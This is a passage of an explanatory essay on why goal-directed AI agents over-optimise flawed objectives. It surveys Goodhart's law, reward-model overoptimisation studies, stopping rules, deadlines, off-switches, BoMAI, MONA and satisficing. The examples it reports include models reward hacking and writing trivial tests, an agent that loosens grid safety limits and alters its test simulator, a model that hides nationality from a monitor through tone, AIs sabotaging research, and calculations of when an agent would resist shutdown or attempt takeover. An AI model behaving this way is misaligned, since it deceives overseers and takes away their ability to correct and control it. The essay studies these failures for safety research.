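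Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger before they can do anything about it. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, far fewer can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. If AIs acquire these abilities in the same order, the first that can improve themselves will hold back until they can control the result. Salib predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability if the choice were left to AIs, which would give people time to solve alignment first. AIs might also sabotage human research into more capable systems by corrupting data or adding bugs. Salib presents this as a possible protection for humanity, but it would also let AIs secretly decide what people could build.

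Salib's argument is weakest for improvements that don't change an AI's goals. Faster chips, more memory and extra copies would make an AI more capable without retraining. Salib replies that an AI running much faster might develop different priorities, that copies could compete with one another, and that people might notice an AI building a chip factory. These risks are real but seem smaller than the risk of training a new mind, and an AI could limit them by making small changes and testing each one. An AI with a simple goal might also find it easier to check that its successor shares that goal than an AI with complicated, humanlike values would. If so, caution about self-improvement would most restrain the AIs with humanlike values, which are the safer ones.

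In the factory example, the 30 idle days hardly matter to an agent with a long enough future. The risk of creating a successor with the wrong goal still matters, because the agent would lose that whole future. Suppose an upgrade doubles output forever but has a probability q of producing a successor that makes nothing the agent values. For a very patient agent, the upgrade is worthwhile only if 2 × (1 − q) is greater than 1, so q has to be below 50%. This supports Salib's argument, but if the upgrade multiplied output by 1,000, an agent that scores one point per unit would accept any risk below 99.9%.

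A patient agent could also wait and try to solve alignment before upgrading, since a delay takes little away from an endless future. It has less reason to wait if a rival might overtake it or its developers might replace it with a newer model.

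## Pursuing a flawed measure without stopping

An AI agent can do harm without gathering extra resources if its objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designer wants. Exam results are a proxy for learning. At first, pupils who aim for better results mostly learn more, but under enough pressure some will start to cheat. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

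Suppose an agent divides a budget of 10 between two goods. Its designer wants both but measures only one, so the agent's score is m, the amount of the measured good. The true value is √m + √u, where u is the amount of the unmeasured good.

| Measured good m (the agent's score) | Unmeasured good u | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

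Raising m from 2 to 5 increases both the score and the true value. Beyond 5, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, and the last unit added to m lowers the true value more than the previous four combined.

This agent can complete its goal because m can't exceed 10, so an objective doesn't have to be endless to cause this harm. But an agent told to keep raising m has no reason to stop before 10. With the target "reach 5", it would have stopped at the best point.

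### How bad it can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and the proxy counts only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, and the proxy always rewards more of each attribute it counts.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
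- The agent keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or rises without limit if it has none.
- Nobody changes the proxy.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

Their main theorem is that optimising the proxy eventually brings true value to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, the set of possible states with at least a given true value must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that value. Diminishing returns from each attribute help satisfy the second condition.

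In the budget example, the true value stops falling at 3.16 because u can't go below zero. If u stood for water quality, which can go from good to poisonous, the loss could be much larger.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the first two ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The result is eventually worse than the starting point, whichever two attributes the designers choose to measure.

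The theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how long it takes. It also assumes that the proxy ignores at least one attribute completely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that some flawed proxies are harmless. A proxy that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Errors are harmful when they favour particular behaviour, because optimisation then selects for it.

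### Over-optimising reward models

The most careful measurements come from language models. People can't rate every response during training, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. They then optimise the language model for the reward model's score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language models are optimised too far against a proxy. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. They optimised language models against these proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

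They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero if the model behaves exactly as it did at the start and grows as its behaviour changes. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in the gold score:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d × (α − β × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences,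 without a separate reward model.

Those early experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons between responses. They found that if M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

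√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation stops helping and may do harm. This makes endless improvement against a fixed type of feedback look unpromising. By this formula, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

The formula explained about 99% of the variation in peak gains for the smallest proxies, although a plain logarithm did almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from an existing model instead of training a new one, with a reward model again used in place of people.

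*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes the same divergence in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test, the fully trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original. Its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model earned separate rewards for searching, citing sources, using the right format and answering correctly. Its total reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. It had learned to collect the easier rewards without getting the answer right.

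### Knowing when to stop

If the true value rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop early, but the score doesn't show where the peak is. In the budget example, a designer who starts at m = 2 and stops anywhere before 8 ends with a higher true value than at the start.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the true reward. They first trained agents on flawed rewards in small simulated worlds to see how common the problem is. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 tests.

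They explain this geometrically, describing an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible behaviours then form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, following the proxy from inside the shape at first raises both. When the agent's behaviour reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and this new direction can lower the true reward.

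The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its unobstructed rate. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the gain falls below half that rate. Until then, reward cannot have fallen under any reward function within θ of the proxy.

The rule prevented the decline in every test, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It guarantees nothing if the designer underestimates θ, and a designer who has no idea how wrong the proxy is can't use the rule.

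Karwowski and colleagues also found that the decline was less severe for short-sighted agents. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of how a long horizon can make a small error worse. In the example, an agent can reach a goal with a large reward, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy mistakenly gives a twentieth of that reward for every step spent at a useful intermediate point, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will stay at that point and never pursue the goal.

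Developers often use a milder remedy, subtracting a penalty for KL divergence to keep the model close to its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

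Suppose the chance of a response's score being too high by more than t is 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. If the model changes to produce them once in 100,000 responses, its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.0002. It behaves almost exactly as before and is no more useful. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

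Choosing at random among options above a very high threshold, roughly as a quantiliser does, has the same problem when errors are heavy-tailed. If errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to true value, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can raise true value as high as the designer likes, provided it has no upper limit.

They tested two publicly available reward models, whose scores appeared light-tailed. That makes the extreme failure less likely in those models but doesn't make optimisation safe, because errors and true value are probably related. Responses that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also be worse in other ways, which would explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

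A bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### Does almost any goal end in extinction?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the most extreme version of Goodhart's law: that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They take no position on whether it is true, but set out a typical argument for it:

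1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their environment. The agent might also kill people to stop them resisting.
4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent. It could persuade people to help, copy itself, disable the restriction or do something nobody foresaw.

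Kovarik and colleagues then set out what a model would need to test this argument. It can't treat "human" or "harm" as ready-made labels, because the first step depends on these being hard to define. The agent must be able to take apart almost anything, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The model also needs at least one of the escape routes in the fourth step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model falls well short of these requirements, since it represents everything people care about as a list of numbers and has no outcome that stands for extinction.

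A model with all these features may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it, and an experiment could require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, whether or not it is real.

The closest formal result, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), concerns catastrophe in general. The paper describes a highly capable agent whose designer fixes its objective in advance and judges only outcomes. In one example, an agent manages the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designer can forbid any particular trick but can't list them all because there are too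 many.

They prove that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. They suggest that the grid agent's objective could need millions or billions of terabytes.

That estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the safety threshold is a value of 0.5, the corresponding figure for an agent with a random goal is 0.001, and p is one in a billion. The formula then requires about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could easily supply.

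The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that most blackouts are bad. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be huge. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

Even if the extinction claim is true, it concerns the limit of extreme optimisation, which may be unachievable. Pursuing a goal forever is also different from pursuing it to the extreme. A weak agent could work on an endless goal for years and do little damage, while a very powerful one could take a finite goal to extremes in a day.

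The severity of a bad result also depends on what it is compared with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points: the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. When a robot knocks over a vase, the result is only slightly worse than the first. In the budget example, if these values were 4.24 and 0, the result of maximising m would be about a quarter of the way from the first to the second.

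### Correcting the measure along the way

All these results are weaker if people can change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. At each update, the designer measures whichever attributes matter most then. In the budget example, the designer would reward m until it reached 5 and then stop the agent or change the measure. Preventing the agent from affecting unmeasured attributes also helps, and combining the two methods can lead to the best possible state.

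The danger of over-optimisation is a reason to stop early, but it counts against an endless objective only if the proxy is wrong and nobody corrects it in time. A research agent could keep improving its results for years if its designers kept refining how they measured them.

Correction has limits, however. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method also works only if the agent does not interfere with the updates.

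Kovarik and colleagues add that continual feedback can become a target. An agent trained indefinitely on people's reactions is in effect maximising their approval, and may learn to hide problems from them. Designers therefore need evidence that the agent isn't being trained to influence these people, such as results on held-out questions like those that revealed the legal model's falling accuracy.

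## Finite tasks, and why an agent may never count them done

Giving an agent a goal that can be completed may not stop it from pushing a flawed measure too far. The agent should have no reason to continue once it is certain it has finished, but a maximiser stops only when no action would raise its expected score. If it has any doubt that it has finished, it can usually do something more to raise that score.

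### The cauldron in numbers

In his MIRI talk, Nate Soares finds two faults with giving the broom in *Fantasia* a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as whether the workshop floods (−10) or someone dies (−1,000,000). The broom also maximises its expected score, which makes a modest-looking goal open-ended. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will use any spare resources to become surer. It might add water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

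Suppose the broom can check the water level and top it up if it is low, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. A check helps only if the broom can fix what it finds.

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected score | Gain if a check costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| Second | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | −0.00001 |
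| Third | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | −0.000091 |

The broom's doubt never reaches zero, so if checking doesn't lower its score, it never stops checking, even though all its checks together can add at most 0.001 to that score. If each check subtracts 0.0001, the broom checks once and stops, because a second check would add less than it subtracts.

Adding the missing items to the score would also restrain the broom, which pours forever only if nothing in its score counts against pouring. If a flood subtracts 10 points, a gain of 0.00009 points justifies at most about a 1 in 110,000 chance of causing one.

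### A million paperclips

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the same argument to a factory. An AI with the goal of making at least a million paperclips keeps making them after the millionth, in case it has miscounted. If the goal is exactly a million, it stops production but repeatedly counts the paperclips, inspects each one for defects, and builds more computers to look for mistakes it might have missed. A target range of 999,000 to 1,001,000 doesn't prevent this. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives a version with only ten paperclips, which the AI can easily count but might have hallucinated.

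The argument assumes that the AI never becomes certain. This assumption is standard for an agent that reasons with probabilities, though a real program might violate it by accident. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1, so a broom that stored its confidence this way would become certain after fourteen checks. A designer couldn't rely on this rounding, because a program can instead store the probability that it is wrong, and computers handle very small numbers well.

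Extra resources must also keep reducing the doubt. If the AI suspects that its memory is faulty, recounting with the same memory won't help, and there may be no test that can settle whether its whole world is a simulation. But the AI would probably see some chance that more thinking would help, and for a maximiser with nothing else to do, that is enough reason to keep thinking.

The last condition is that nothing the AI cares about counts against the extra effort. This is the easiest condition for a designer to change, and Bostrom makes an exception for agents that lose points for having wide-ranging effects. People mostly escape the problem because they have other things to do, such as catching a train they would miss if they kept going back to check the oven.

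### Charging for effort

The most direct fix is to subtract a penalty, which can be tiny, from the score for each unit of effort. In the cauldron example, cutting the penalty for a check from 0.0001 to a billionth raises the number of worthwhile checks only from one to six. But this assumes each check removes the same fraction of the remaining doubt. If the doubt after n checks were instead 0.001/(n + 1), the broom would make 999 checks at the smaller penalty.

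In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe power-seeking as partly a problem of an AI "trying too hard". They accept that lazy people are in one sense very safe to be around, but doubt that anyone knows how to make a very intelligent AI reliably lazy.

Even a designer who could set the penalty for effort exactly would have to decide what counts as effort. Penalizing only the agent's own work gives it a reason to pass that work to something else. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of the companion, points out that most lazy people can't cheaply create servants who are smarter and more driven than they are. A capable AI might be able to create such servants. Effort is also a poor measure of harm, since diverting a river through the workshop might take less work than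 carrying buckets.

### Deadlines and off switches

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or improve its own mind, because doing so would delay the milk. Gallow uses the example to show that some goals give an agent no reason to gather resources, however intelligent it is.

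An agent told to deliver milk as soon as possible has a reason to avoid large projects on the way, because they would delay the delivery. That reason disappears once the agent believes it has delivered the milk. It might have gone to the wrong house, and since "as soon as possible" sets no deadline, late milk still scores better than none. The agent could therefore turn the Earth into computers to make sure it had delivered the milk to the right house.

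"Deliver the milk within ten minutes" works better, because nothing the agent does after ten minutes can change the score. A short deadline also rules out most large investments, as it did for the second factory.

But a deadline doesn't prevent excess before the deadline arrives. A broom that has to fill the cauldron by 1 p.m. and finishes at noon has an hour to keep pouring. The agent may also doubt its clock. If it thinks there is one chance in a million that the clock is fast, work after the deadline still has a little expected value. A timer that cuts the power would stop this extra work, and the agent would have little reason to resist, because it would expect to gain almost nothing from the extra time.

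Switching the agent off by hand is harder, since a maximiser with work left to do will have an incentive to prevent it. Soares considers a broom that scores 1 for being suspended if someone has pressed a button. If suspension is more certain than a full cauldron, the broom will try to get Mickey to press the button. The designer can remove this incentive by adding a bonus that makes the broom's expected score the same whether or not the button is pressed. But the broom then plans as though nobody will ever press the button, and has no incentive to preserve the code that responds to it. Soares had no design that avoided both problems.

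### Goals that renew every year

Another fix is to make the goal repeat, for example "make exactly a million paperclips each year". An agent that seized the world's resources to recount this year's paperclips could provoke people to fight back, and then it might make none next year. Suppose the agent sees a one in a million chance that it missed this year's goal, and it has 100 years ahead. Seizing resources isn't worthwhile if doing so carries more than a one in 100 million chance of missing the goal in all of those years.

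But the agent now has a long future to protect. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone shuts it down for good, it expects about 63 successful years out of 100, and could gain up to 37 more by making shutdown impossible. If a failed takeover scores 0, as in the earlier comparison of agents, it would attempt any takeover with more than a 63% chance of success. An agent that is 99.9% sure it has delivered the milk would need more than a 99.9% chance. So a renewing goal gives the agent less reason to keep checking but much more reason to resist shutdown.

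Giving the goal a final year would help. If the goal ended after three years, the agent would expect 2.94 successful years out of 3 and would need a 98% chance of success.

### Limits on scope

Readers of *Superintelligence 12* proposed capping the energy an AI may use, the computing steps it may take and the area it may affect. One reader suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips without disturbing the world, arguing that an AI able to understand the first part of that instruction could also understand the rest. That may well be true of language models, but an AI can understand an instruction without having it as a goal.

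Such limits have to apply to what the agent does, not just to what it cares about. Bostrom points out that an agent that cares only about one small region might still gather resources from everywhere else, to build defences around that region or computers to plan for it. A cap on energy avoids this if it covers everything under the agent's control. But control is hard to define, because an agent could persuade people to build a power station for it while using very little energy itself.

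### What makes a goal a task

Yudkowsky combines several of these limits by defining a task as a goal that an agent can fully satisfy with limited space, time and effort. One way to test a goal is to look for an endless series of plans, each taking more effort and scoring slightly higher. "Fill the cauldron by 1 p.m." fails the test when a maximiser pursues it, because another bucket always makes success slightly more likely. It passes if the agent accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, though such thresholds have their own problems.

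Every part of the agent must have a goal that can be completed. Soares and Yudkowsky both warn about a subprocess that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible. A broom could finish filling its cauldron and still try to acquire more computers, because that subprocess keeps searching for a better way to compress its records.

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes what a safe task-completing AI would have to get right if asked to paint all cars pink. It shouldn't fill the universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything in case some of it counts as a car. It should take no more resources than the job needs, and ask before acquiring new ones or developing new technology. An abort button would have to stop both the AI and any machines it had built.

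Telling the AI to minimise its side effects isn't enough, because it might pursue that goal to extremes too. It could freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the new paint. Yudkowsky wants "mild optimization", where the AI paints the cars while keeping its side effects fairly small, decides that this is going well enough, and stops. He lists mild optimization as an open problem.

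Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's list that an AI could learn most of these limits from people's judgements of its plans. People would reject a plan with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky doesn't expect an AI to learn this easily and wants researchers to solve the problems themselves.

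Christiano also described a robot meant to put a block in a slot. It held the block far from the slot, in a position where its cameras seemed to show the block inside. Christiano thought the researchers had solved this by giving the robot information about the position of its joints. This robot needed a better check on its work, so a designer who suppresses checking altogether may get an agent that stops too soon.

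### Services with a budget

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI can provide nearly everything people want through services that are each limited in scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and a more intelligent version wouldn't need a bigger goal. Developing the translator, consulting users, supplying computers and monitoring quality are all separate tasks. Each must finish without undue cost or delay, so long-term projects such as gathering resources would be wasteful, and developers can train systems to avoid them.

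A job can have a narrow subject and still be unlimited. Drexler recalls Minsky remarking that an AI could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. By contrast, "Play the best move you can find in one minute on this computer" would be a limited job.

The budget protects people only if the system can't exceed it. A translation system performs a set computation and returns a sentence, and it can't buy more computers. An agent with internet access and a bank account can do much more. Drexler warns that a learning system with such access might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices if its objective were to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts.

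### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed BoMAI, an agent whose limits are partly physical. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door or time runs out. If the operator opens the door early, the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

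BoMAI maximises only its reward for the current episode. It can influence the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until that episode's rewards are final. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it, even if it can see how to get some. It may still check its work excessively, but only until the episode ends.

BoMAI has to learn how the world works, so it starts with a large set of possible models and uses whichever seems most probable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. Cohen and his co-authors prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They also prove that it calls on the mentor less and less because it starts with only a finite amount to learn, which is also why the Inq agent explores less and less.

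The safety proof is harder because two models can fit everything the agent has seen and still give it different incentives. The reward is the number the operator types in the first model and the number in the computer's memory in the second. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later altered the memory.

BoMAI therefore starts with a bias against models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. If a model needs ℓ memory cells, its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of ten billion. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that tracks events outside.

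Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually settles on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof needs two main assumptions:

- **The truth is on the list.** The agent's set of models includes the real world, and it also considers the mentor's actual way of choosing actions. The agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, so nobody could run it.
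- **Ambition takes memory.** Any sufficiently accurate model that would give the agent a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this is thin. Among the better programs on a public reinforcement-learning leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

The guarantee covers only the long run. For the period before that, "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" argues informally that BoMAI would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

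The sealed room doesn't make BoMAI honest either, since BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. It has no incentive to defend that proposal because it maximizes only the current episode's reward.

### Training with a short horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to agents that work in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for all the later rewards it leads to. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives an action credit only for

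immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so trivial that almost any code would pass. Its code scored high on its own tests and low on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

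In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the new text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the new text instead. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and did about as well as possible without using nationality.

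The third setting was a small grid world where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could score with a second box by blocking the camera, and the extra point offset the penalty for up to 100 more steps. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more likely it was to block the camera. When the approval was unreliable, an agent with a very short horizon often failed to do the job. But even with very unreliable approval, the agent succeeded without blocking the camera at some intermediate horizons.

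The experiments are small, and the researchers built an opportunity to cheat into each one. But both methods used the same rewards, so the horizon accounts for the difference. The experiments don't show whether short-horizon training leaves a language model with short-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues say only that it removes one incentive to cheat over several steps, and that a model might still do so for other reasons.

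MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. In 2025 MONA's creators advised against using it on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

### Long projects, chains of tasks and competitors

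Much valuable work takes years or has no obvious end, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that "passivity is in tension with usefulness". *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a forum essay, argues that an AI able to finish long jobs must keep returning to its target when something gets in the way. Humans, for example, found new ways to eat well after hunting a prey animal to extinction. This persistence looks a lot like wanting something, but it doesn't have to be endless, since someone who overcomes many obstacles to get a good meal will stop eating when full. Drexler adds that even the broad pursuit of better technology is made up of many research jobs, each with limits.

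Even if each of those jobs is limited, their combined effect may not be. Drexler accepts that an economy of AI services would tend to acquire resources and improve its own technology, but denies that this makes it an agent with a will. The distinction matters for predicting whether such an economy would resist control, but the economy could still use people's land and electricity. Small risks also accumulate. If each task had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, 10,000 independent tasks would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

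Short steps can also add up to a long plan. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for each summary on the decision a second, fixed model made after reading it. The first model received credit only for its own step, but again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because this steered the second model towards decisions that scored well. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out.

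The last objection is that limited agents will lose to unlimited ones. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies in a competitive industry won't build lazy AIs, partly because users don't want them. But a limited agent needn't be lazy. Someone who pays for a translation wants it to be accurate and on time, and gains nothing from a translator that keeps checking it for a year.

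Limits reduce performance on some jobs. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find it very hard to learn such a move, because an overseer wouldn't see why it was good. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the limited agent would simply be a worse player. In the programming experiment, the score was flawed and the limited agent did the real job better, though a company that looked only at the score would still have chosen the other agent.

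Limited agents are at the greatest disadvantage when a rival can reinvest what it earns. An agent that runs one factory within a fixed budget will fall behind one that keeps building more factories, even if both make excellent paperclips. The limited agent's developer could raise its budget to keep up, but would then give up the limit that made the agent safe.

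## Satisficing and other ways of choosing without maximising

A maximiser with a deadline or a budget still looks for the best plan within those limits. A designer can instead make the agent accept a plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced this idea, called "satisficing", in the 1950s. In Simon's version, a decision-maker sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and stops at the first option that reaches it.

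Satisficing can require much less information than maximising. *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection of philosophical essays, describes someone at a racetrack who can bet $10 on either of two horses or make no bet. A maximiser has to estimate each horse's chance of winning. A satisficer who is content to go home with the money they brought needs no estimates, because not betting guarantees that result.

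### Declining a better offer

Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to choose less than the best. Michael Slote argues in his Tanner Lectures that it can, even for a self-interested person. One of his examples is a house seller who accepts a satisfactory offer at once, although waiting a few days for a higher one would involve no cost or risk.

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, replies that satisficing makes sense only as a rule for when to stop looking. A diner who takes the first decent meal in a cafeteria saves time for more important things. But suppose the seller receives two satisfactory offers on the same day, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000. The seller can't justify taking the lower offer by saying it is satisfactory, because the higher one is too.

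Slote answers that rational people don't need a reason for every choice. Someone might grab a blouse from the closet without being able to say why they chose that one. Schmidtz agrees that leaving small choices to impulse can be sensible, since comparing blouses takes time. But he denies that this excuses knowingly taking the worse of two offers. Schmidtz seems right about a seller who would like the extra $10,000, but if the seller has no use for the money, the higher offer isn't better.

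Schmidtz also distinguishes satisficing, which is a way of pursuing a goal, from moderation, which concerns how much someone wants. A person who aims to be a millionaire by thirty may stop there, but the target isn't modest. An AI that stops at a trillion paperclips would also be a satisficer with an immodest target.

The designer of an AI can program a threshold without settling what is rational. But Schmidtz's argument points to a practical difficulty. If the agent still scores ten paperclips higher than nine, it has a reason by its own measure to get the tenth, and only its rule for choosing stops it.

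### A threshold is not a ceiling

An AI satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches its threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines one whose threshold is nine paperclips. It meets the threshold once it is 90% sure it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser that scores one point per paperclip would keep making more. If its score stopped rising at nine, it would keep counting its paperclips to become more certain that it had nine.

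The table compares four invented plans. In the last column, no paperclip after the ninth adds to the score.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected score with a ceiling of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten, with a 90% chance of success | 9 | 8.1 |
| Make ten and inspect them, with a 99% chance of success | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| Seize the world's factories, with a 99.9% chance of making a trillion | 999 billion | 8.991 |
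| Take a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten million | 10 | 0.000009 |

Both maximisers seize the factories, one for the extra paperclips and the other for the extra certainty. The satisficer can choose the first plan, which neither maximiser would choose, but it can also choose any of the other three, because all four plans reach its threshold.

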